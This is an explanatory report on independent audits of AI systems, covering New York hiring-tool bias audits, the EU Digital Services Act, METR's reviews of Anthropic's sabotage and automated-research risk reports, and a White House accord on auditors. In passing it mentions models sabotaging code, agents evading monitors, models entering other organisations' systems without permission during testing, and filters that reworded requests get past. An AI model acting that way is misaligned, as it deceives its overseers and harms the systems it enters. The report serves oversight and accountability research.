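In June 2025, Harver tested its game-based assessment on 2024 data. It counted candidates as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile, the default cut-off for a recommendation, although clients can change it. The tool selected 54.0% of women and 54.5% of men, a ratio of 0.99. Among the larger racial groups, Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, and Asian applicants the lowest, at 53.9%, a ratio of 0.91. BABL AI then reviewed Harver's testing and gave the tool a "Pass".

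| Harver's summary | BABL AI's report |
|---|---|
| The findings indicate compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased" | The audit "did not certify that the model is “bias-free”" |
| The assessments "meet the required standards for fairness" | Harver's testing and results met BABL AI's criteria "in all material respects" |
| The audit ensures that Harver's tools are "legally compliant" | The audit is for New York's law only, excludes its rules on notices and takes no position on whether the law covers the tool |

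The law specifies what employers must calculate but not what result they must achieve, so the "required standards for fairness" do not exist. BABL AI's criteria don't set a minimum either. If a ratio is below 0.80, the company must provide a justification "based on the potential sources of such outcome". A tool with a ratio of 0.60 could therefore pass if its maker gave an adequate explanation. The "Pass" means Harver did the testing properly, and readers have to judge the ratios for themselves.

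The ratios are good, but they exclude the 317,513 applicants, 67% of the roughly 475,000 total, whose race Harver did not know. Suppose the excluded applicants had the same racial mix as the others, and the tool selected Black applicants at the same rate in both groups. The overall ratio for Asian applicants would then be below 0.80 if the tool selected 44% or fewer of the Asian applicants in the excluded group, compared with the 54% it selected in the other group. There is no particular reason to expect such a large difference, but Harver could have made it easier to judge by publishing the selection rate for all the excluded applicants, which it could calculate without knowing their race.

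Harver also labels ratios between 0.9 and 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias". With this many applicants, the gap of five percentage points between Asian and Black applicants is about 12 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The gap might have a cause other than bias, such as differences in the jobs each group applied for. BABL AI's criteria required Harver to calculate statistical significance, but the published tables contain only the number of applicants, the selection rates and the ratios.

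The figures also combine many clients and jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues separated pymetrics' earlier results by position, they found adverse impact that did not show in the overall ratio. Readers can't check from Harver's summary whether the same was true in 2024.

Gerchick and colleagues mention an auditor that awards passes but, as far as they could find, had never published a report in which a client failed in any respect. They cite BABL AI's reports as examples. The lack of published failures may be partly because BABL AI advises unprepared companies before their audits begin, and partly because a client that failed would be reluctant to publish the report. People who see only the published passes can't tell how hard it is to get one.

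### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the consumer department had no effective system for enforcing it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. State auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Complaints would probably have revealed few violations even if the line had worked perfectly, because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored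 them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department's review left out companies that had published nothing.

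Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The State Comptroller found that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department's review of 32 companies suggests the Comptroller was right.

In its reply, the department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had done little to look for them, so the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it resisted the proposals that might have uncovered silent employers, such as finding out why so few people complain and looking for violations without waiting for complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential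 violations.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, so both have a commercial interest in predicting tougher enforcement. The prediction has since become more plausible. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner, a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the proposed rules it describes concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, not bias audits. As of August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described the same three duties: a yearly audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates.

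Connecticut drew on New York's law but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees when an automated tool is a substantial factor in a decision, what the tool is for and which personal data it analyses. They won't have to test the tool for bias or publish the results if they do, though they will have some reason to test because courts may consider such tests in discrimination cases.

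### The European Union's stricter rules

The Digital Services Act closes several gaps in New York's law. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of adverts and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

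| | New York's Local Law 144 | The Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | Largely the employer | The European Commission, which names the platforms |
| What the auditor has to conclude | Nothing beyond the figures | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" |
| What happens after a bad result | The employer must publish it | The company must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, and publish both documents |
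| Who receives the report | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | The Commission, a national regulator and the public |

A platform on the Commission's list can't claim that the law doesn't apply to it, so a missing audit is plainly a violation. Auditors who could not examine something or reach an opinion have to explain why. The Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels. The company has up to three months after receiving the report to publish it, and may remove confidential information from the published version.

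The company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act limits the pressure this puts on the auditor by banning fees that depend on the audit's outcome and by barring auditors who have sold the company other services on the same subjects in the previous year. It also requires a change of auditor after ten years, much longer than the three-year limit that failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

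The Act is also much clearer about some duties than others. An auditor can search a platform's advert archive for 500 adverts known to have run and count how many are missing. It is far harder to decide whether a platform has done enough to reduce its risks to elections or to teenagers' mental health, because the Act sets no level of harm that would count as a failure. One auditor might be satisfied if the platform assessed the risk, held the right meetings and changed its recommendation system, while another might want evidence that teenagers were better off afterwards. Both could publish a "positive" conclusion about the same duty, and readers would have to study the methods to find out what each auditor had checked.

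## What do outside assessments of the leading AI developers tell the public?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let outside groups examine some of their AI models, and the public learns most when those groups publish their own reports. In May 2026, the research group METR published its view that one of Anthropic's safety reports did not adequately support the report's conclusion. More often, the developer publishes only a short passage about the testing, with little detail on how the testers worked. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors, but the agreement doesn't specify whether the public will see what the auditors find.

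### How testers' findings reach the public

A developer can describe outside tests in the system card that accompanies a new model, or the testers can write their own report. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The model's system card had a section on an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause large-scale harm, and METR also published its own report.

OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

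OpenAI used the checklist to confirm facts that METR couldn't check for itself, so readers can't see exactly what the company vouched for. OpenAI also received the interim report only six days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a serious problem.

OpenAI released several models under the name GPT-5, and METR didn't make clear in its report which one it had tested. Sato confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that METR should have specified this in the report, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point.

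Few outside assessments are this open. Brundage and colleagues found that many system cards are vague about who the testers were and what they did. They add that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Readers rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, whether its results would hold more widely, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. When testers get confidential information, the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, so they know these arrangements well but also have a professional interest in more auditing.

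### What developers regard as good practice

If a system card says that outside experts assessed a model for biological risks, the experts might have spent weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of it. They might also have spent an afternoon reading the company's test results, or written some of the test questions without ever seeing the model's answers.

The leading developers draw a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The report gives three purposes for outside assessments.

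| Purpose | What the outsiders do | What a reader can learn from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, or check its methods and reasoning | The developer tested properly and drew fair conclusions |
| Robustness | Test the model with methods they choose themselves, or try to get round its safeguards | The safety claim survived someone else's test |
| Supplementation | Provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks | The developer had specialist help |

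In the third case, the outsiders are closer to temporary staff than to auditors. A biologist who designs a test for a developer may greatly improve its testing without judging whether its safety claim is true. A system card should therefore state the purpose of the outsiders' work as well as their names.

Confirmation can also mean several things, including running the developer's test again, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends especially for surprising results and those close to a danger threshold. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 47. If the model's true chance of solving each task is 47%, a second run would reach 50 or more about 31% of the time. The developer could therefore avoid the safeguards through luck, or by running the test several times and reporting a low score.

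In a methodology review, outsiders instead check whether the test measures the right thing. A model that does well in a hacking competition may be good at puzzles but poor at attacking real networks, and a biology exam may measure general knowledge when the danger lies in laboratory skills. Such a review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. In a third type, the holistic review, outsiders check the developer's whole argument, from test results to safety conclusion, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

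The Forum recommends that reviewers and developers exchange comments during a holistic review. This helps reviewers correct misunderstandings, but it also gives the developer a chance to persuade reviewers to drop an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Readers could judge how well this limit worked if reviewers published both their draft and final conclusions.

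The Forum's report describes what members do or are considering but sets no standards, so nobody can hold a company to it. Developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how thorough the assessment should be. The Forum also concedes that few organisations can do this work and that their results are hard to compare, because there are no technical standards for testing dangerous abilities.

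### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and it has invited METR to check the reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered a trial run, examined whether two models might do serious damage by acting on their own, for example by hiding flaws in software they were asked to write. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same danger from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that a model could automate research, in AI or any other field, with catastrophic results.

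| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk is very low |
| METR's review | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| METR's opinion of the report | Some issues in the reasoning | Evidence generally clear, but more analysis needed in places | Does not adequately support its conclusion |

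These are holistic reviews in the Forum's sense. METR was assessing Anthropic's argument about the models, much as Larkfield's auditor assessed the company's bias testing and not the tool. Anthropic could have given too little evidence and still have been right that the risk was very low, so the negative opinion in the last column doesn't mean that the risk was high. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's report would have thought the case much stronger than METR did, even though METR had also seen non-public material.

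METR (2026) published two versions of this last review because Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response. In the updated version, METR took the expected changes into account and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. It promised another update if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can see what METR thought before and after the company responded, which most audit reports don't show.

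METR had good access by the standards of the field. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other materials for both sabotage reviews, and METR also drew on interviews for the pilot. But the pilot's reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. They acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review, and thought testing would need to improve as models become able to subvert it.

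The public saw less than METR did. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic says it removed text that could help people misuse the model, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publishing it. A company could easily use the second reason to hide something embarrassing. An outsider who has read both the full and redacted versions can help check for this, and METR (2025) judged the redactions in the pilot report justified on balance.

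METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Not being paid removes the most obvious reason to be lenient, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. The harsh opinion of May 2026 is some evidence that METR doesn't soften its findings to keep its access.

### What the reviews came too late for or left out

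Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before it published the sabotage report, and METR's review appeared a month later, too late to affect the decision to release the model. The review may have improved Anthropic's next report. By the time METR published its review of automated research in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Each review also had a narrow subject. When Anthropic announced the pilot report, it accurately summarised the conclusion as a very low, but not fully negligible, risk from "misaligned autonomous actions". The phrase refers to harm that a model causes by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, so it excludes attacks that a person uses the model to plan. A customer who remembered only "very low risk" and METR's name could easily mistake the review for a general safety rating.

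Later events showed that a review of one section can leave much unchecked. Anthropic had allowed contractors to hold 133 million conversations with its models while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later acknowledged that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". People use these platforms to rate its models' answers. Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

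A few contractors had also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, and the route stayed open for several weeks. METR's review of the February report covered automated research, so it gave no assurance about who could access the models or which filters were on. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own published estimate, which vendors of hiring software rarely do. But the case shows that a developer may not know which parts of its business an outsider should examine.

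### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader approach, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. METR wanted to know what harm these agents could do inside each company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

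The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. A system card for a released model can't cover this danger well, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. This arrangement protects METR's conclusions more than readers' ability to check them. If an internal log showed an agent evading its monitors, the company could stop METR from publishing the log, and METR would have to express its concern without its best evidence.

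METR partly solves this problem by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the redacted material would have changed those conclusions. Any auditor could easily add a similar statement to a public summary.

### What the White House accord says about auditors

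On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets out four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

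1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

The concern about hacking was topical because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

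Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord, under which companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The words "as intended" greatly limit what a good result would mean, because the company decides what its controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer's only defence against bioweapons is a filter that blocks 50 listed phrases. If the auditor tries all 50 and the filter blocks each one, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though anyone could get past it by rewording the request. SOC 2 reports have the same weakness, since they judge a company partly against its own commitments.

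The words "auditor or evaluator" also leave companies a wide choice. One company could keep its promise by hiring accountants to check its records, and another by hiring hackers to attack its models, but customers would learn quite different things from the two.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, now listed in xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

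| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

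The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards an auditor could judge them against. This could work well if the auditors point out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking work that is partly their own.

The board committee could also hold its first meeting before an auditor has found anything, since the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Its commitment on auditors also doesn't set minimum qualifications, define independence or require a public report. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, receive a critical report a year later and show it only to its board. None of the six companies appears to have announced its choice of auditor by 6 December.

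### The case for the accord and its critics

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised on the day of the signing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories also have a commercial reason to support the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord also mentions building trust with customers and the public.

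A voluntary agreement has advantages here. The companies are due to hire auditors only three months after signing, and it would be hard to write a good law while experts still disagree about how to test these models. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Because the list of companies is short and public and they share a deadline, it is also much easier to notice a company without an auditor than a New York employer without a required bias audit, since outsiders can't tell which employers need one.

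But the same list makes hiring an auditor almost useless for telling the six companies apart. If they all have one, customers will need to know what each auditor examined and found, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell them. The companies' own meetings may produce demanding standards, or ones that even the least careful member can easily meet.

The most detailed criticism comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the outcome. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped to design the controls, accepts a narrow scope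 and then issues a favourable report.

Readers can check this criticism against the accord's wording, and it holds up regardless of who makes it. Desai's proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, call for more caution. Disclosure would help readers and impose little burden. Accreditation would help established firms like Schellman, but it might keep out research groups that know far more about how models misbehave. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, which is a good reason to include both on a team.

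Government testers could avoid depending on a developer's fees, but they may face political pressure instead. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, works on AI safety. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. An administration that has publicly backed the accord might not welcome a finding that a signatory's model was dangerous.

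Companies may also overstate what their new auditors find, though consumer-protection law could restrain them. Andrew Ferguson, now a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines, took a strict view of ambiguous claims in the IntelliVision case. If regulators apply that view, a developer whose auditor found only that its filters work as intended would need much more evidence before it could advertise its model as "independently audited for safety".

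## What should audit reports have to disclose, and who should set the rules?

The hospital that bought Larkfield's tool did not know that race records were missing, how little the auditor had checked, or how the marketing department had changed the auditor's conclusion. Researchers, accountants and lawmakers have proposed rules to address each of these problems. Auditors could start writing better reports now at little cost, but making auditors independent would require someone with the power to choose, pay or inspect them. A study of forensic software also casts doubt on whether a written standard improves audits, since five audits could have complied with one without serving its purpose.

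### Reports that leave out what readers need

Tomar proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard, a list of nine items that every fairness audit should publish. It is meant for audits that compare several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommend one. Larkfield's auditor looked at a single finished tool, so the last column of this table adapts some of the items.

| Field | What the report should state | What Larkfield would have to publish |
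|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended | Every version and setting it tried before the one it submitted |
| 2. Selection rule | How the audit chose between them, and how much accuracy it would give up | The pass mark of 0.80, and how it weighed fairness against accuracy |
| 3. Identical candidates | Which methods produce the same predictions | Which of its versions rank applicants identically |
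| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the result changes in a rerun with complete records | How far chance could move the ratio of 0.85 (between 0.82 and 0.88 if half the applicants were women) |
| 5. Known records | How many people's race and sex are on record | Race for about 34,000 of 40,000 applicants |
| 6. Pattern of gaps | Whether some groups' records are missing more often | What it knows about the other 6,000, such as their selection rate |
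| 7. Combined groups | Gaps between groups such as Black women and White men | Selection rates for each combination of race and sex |
| 8. Accuracy for the worst-served group | That group's figure, beside the figure for everyone | Nothing, because the contract left out whether high scorers make good employees |
| 9. Worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often this changes between reruns | The group it selected least often, and whether that was the same group every month |

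Larkfield can't fill in field 8, but buyers would still learn from the blank that nobody had checked whether the tool picks good staff. Field 1 would make repeated attempts harder to hide, since a vendor that tested twelve versions and submitted the one with the best ratio would have to disclose it.

Tomar's own experiment shows why field 4 matters. In it, an audit recommended one of five ways to train a prediction model. When Tomar hid some people's race and sex from these methods, the audit recommended a different method in 37.3% of comparisons. But the audit was unstable even with complete records. When Tomar restored every record and reran the audit with different random numbers, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. A regulator who saw only the 37.3% figure would probably blame the missing records.

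The reruns also drew partly different samples of people, so some of that 53.8% comes from sampling. Tomar hid the records only from the training methods, then measured the results with complete records. Larkfield has a worse problem because it is missing records it needs for the measurement itself.

The experiment also gives a good reason to include field 8. One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups' error rates match, narrowed the gap between combined groups by 8.7 percentage points. But accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both for the population and for the worst-served group. On a measure that gives each outcome equal weight, it fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for that group. A company could truthfully advertise the smaller gap without telling customers that accuracy had fallen, even for the worst-served group.

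Tomar notes that fields 5, 7 and 8 largely repeat what New York's Local Law 144 already requires, while no existing standard seems to cover fields 3, 4 and 9. Reporting the fields takes little extra work, since an auditor needs one extra run and some further calculations on data the company already has. But companies also have commercial and legal reasons to leave out a bad figure, so Tomar is too optimistic in concluding that "only convention stands in the way". No one has yet tested whether the nine fields help the regulators and buyers they are meant for.

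Even with nine complete answers, the hospital would not have learned that the audit covered shop jobs, because Tomar's fields are about how to interpret statistics. Brundage and colleagues would require more basic information: what the audit covered, what it left out and why, how strong the assurance is, the auditor's reasoning and reservations, and any recommended repairs. The reason for an omission can matter as much as the omission, since a buyer should react very differently to "we ran out of time to examine age" than to "the company refused to let us examine age".

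### Showing how deep the audit went

Two reports could answer all these questions even if one auditor had spent three weeks with the public product and the other three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose making this difference visible with four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers.

| Level and duration | Access | How confident the auditor can be | What the audit could still miss |
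|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, including some with safety filters off, plus a few internal documents | Found no glaring problem in one system, but took much of the company's word on trust | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate: at least several months | Grey-box access, internal safety arguments, records of decisions, staff interviews | Repeated some of the company's tests and checked that staff followed procedure | Problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
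| 3. High: several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Conclusion is very likely to be true | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4. Very high: continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

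They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 involves auditors running their own tests, so Larkfield's auditor would not reach even that level.

Audits at the higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may protect its public chatbot well but give a particular customer a less protected version, or secure its product carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal. In one real case, contractors used Anthropic's models with the bioweapon filters off, a risk outside the part that auditors were examining.

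Cost is the most obvious objection. Brundage and colleagues guess that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer could pay that, but a small vendor of hiring software could not, so any general rule would have to match the level to the possible harm.

Developers also worry, with some reason, that an auditor with full access could leak a model worth billions or carry one client's methods to another. Companies considering a merger already manage similar risks by giving confidential files to a separate team that takes no part in business decisions. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or split the material between teams. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used software and secure hardware that protected both the model and the tests, though only on small systems not in commercial use. The tests also need to stay secret from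 the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

The most serious objection is that the methods don't exist yet. *Can AI be Auditable? (2025)* points out that the few available frameworks for AI audits disagree on scope, measures and methods, so two level 2 audits might have little in common. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already possible and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment. Levels 3 and 4 are better treated as research goals for now, because a law requiring them would probably lead auditors to label reports "level 3" without being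 able to do the work.

### Choosing, paying and inspecting auditors

Accreditation is the most developed remedy for incompetent auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, applies to firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditation bodies use it to judge whether a certifier has staff who understand AI and audits its clients consistently. This should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more comparable, but they still cover only how a company manages AI. A firm that only audits hiring tools for bias doesn't need this accreditation, and an accredited certifier may know little about measuring bias.

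Brundage and colleagues want a separate accreditation scheme for auditors of leading AI models, with extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. Unaccredited experts could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which is a sensible answer to the worry that accreditation would keep out specialist researchers.

A competent auditor may still depend on the client. The simplest remedy is to disclose who paid, how much of the auditor's income comes from the client, whether the auditor owns shares in the client, and which of the auditor's staff used to work there. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, all paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

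Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The best reason to go beyond disclosure is the Gujarat experiment, in which assigned and centrally paid auditors reported far fewer false passes. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from an outside source at level 3, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the client. The accord leaves companies to find their own auditors and does nothing to advance those alternatives.

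Minimum rules can also lead auditors to do no more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems (2024)* argues that New York's law gives auditors a reason to meet only its minimum independence requirements, whether or not these are enough to protect the quality of the audit. An auditor who turned down more clients than the law required would lose business to one who didn't.

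Someone therefore has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an audit standards board modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of public companies. It would be a non-profit, able to pay competitive salaries, but the government would approve its standards. The board could set rules for audits, repeat some of them, publish the results, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

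Such a board could easily end up serving the industry it supervises, because most people with the right expertise work there or would like to. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving many seats to outsiders and letting several governments appoint and remove members. The board would also have to take sides on questions that experts dispute, such as how to measure fairness, because any rule precise enough to enforce will favour one definition over another.

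Inspection is probably the more valuable half of the board's work. On paper, Gujarat already had strict rules for auditors, but false reports were still routine.

Stricter supervision could also deter good auditors. A small firm that publishes a critical report might be sued by a much larger company, and that risk might lead it to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that victims should still be able to sue either the developer or the auditor.

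### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026 the AICPA, which writes the standards for SOC 2, announced a joint product with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that certifies and insures AI agents. The product combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

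The combination makes sense because AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself, which SOC 2 lacks. For example, the accounting firm KPMG had AIUC-1 tests done on aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarises what they know. KPMG (2026) announced that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts, unsafe content and hidden instructions designed to hijack it.

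A buyer needs to know the pass mark and the number of failures as well as the number of tests. By a common rule of thumb, if 900 independent attempts to hijack an agent all failed, that would rule out a success rate above about 0.3%. If only 100 of the 900 tests were hijacking attempts, the limit would be about 3%, which is high for an agent that handles confidential interviews every day.

AIUC has several interests in the result because it writes the standard, approves the auditors who apply it, and sells insurance. The audit firms gain a new service to sell. Schellman was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, and Desai, its chief executive, called AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents". KPMG had just earned a certificate under the standard when it joined the group that shapes it. Accountants in general would benefit from more demand for this work, and Accounting Today's *Accountants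 well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart call the profession ideally placed to do it. Two of Brundage's co-authors work at AIUC, and their paper recommends more auditing and clearer insurance rules.

Insurance might nevertheless make AIUC stricter. Suppose it earns $50,000 for certifying an agent, and an unsound agent has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million insured loss. If AIUC sold no insurance, it would gain $50,000 by passing the unsound agent. If it also insures the agent, it can expect to lose $200,000 on claims, so it does better to fail the agent unless the premium covers that loss. But this incentive exists only when the customer buys the insurance along with the certificate, and only for losses the policy covers. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased agent will probably never make a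 claim.

Customers also gain. Companies selling agents often have to answer a different security questionnaire for each buyer, and one thorough report could replace many of them. But customers will have to read carefully, because the AICPA is now putting SOC 2 into a product that the partners call an "assurance certification", even though the AICPA's Pawlicki insists that SOC 2 is not a certification.

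The standards behind both halves are also changing. Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, says that AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter to keep up with new abilities and incidents. This helps keep the tests current, but two agents certified in the same year may have faced different tests, so a certificate should name the edition. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA has published a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, so the joint product may launch before the new criteria are final.

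### Rules for advertising an audit

A good report does not help people who see only the advertisement. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary only if the auditor confirms that the summary is fair. Under that rule, Larkfield's auditor would have had to reject the claim "Independent audit confirms our hiring AI is fair".

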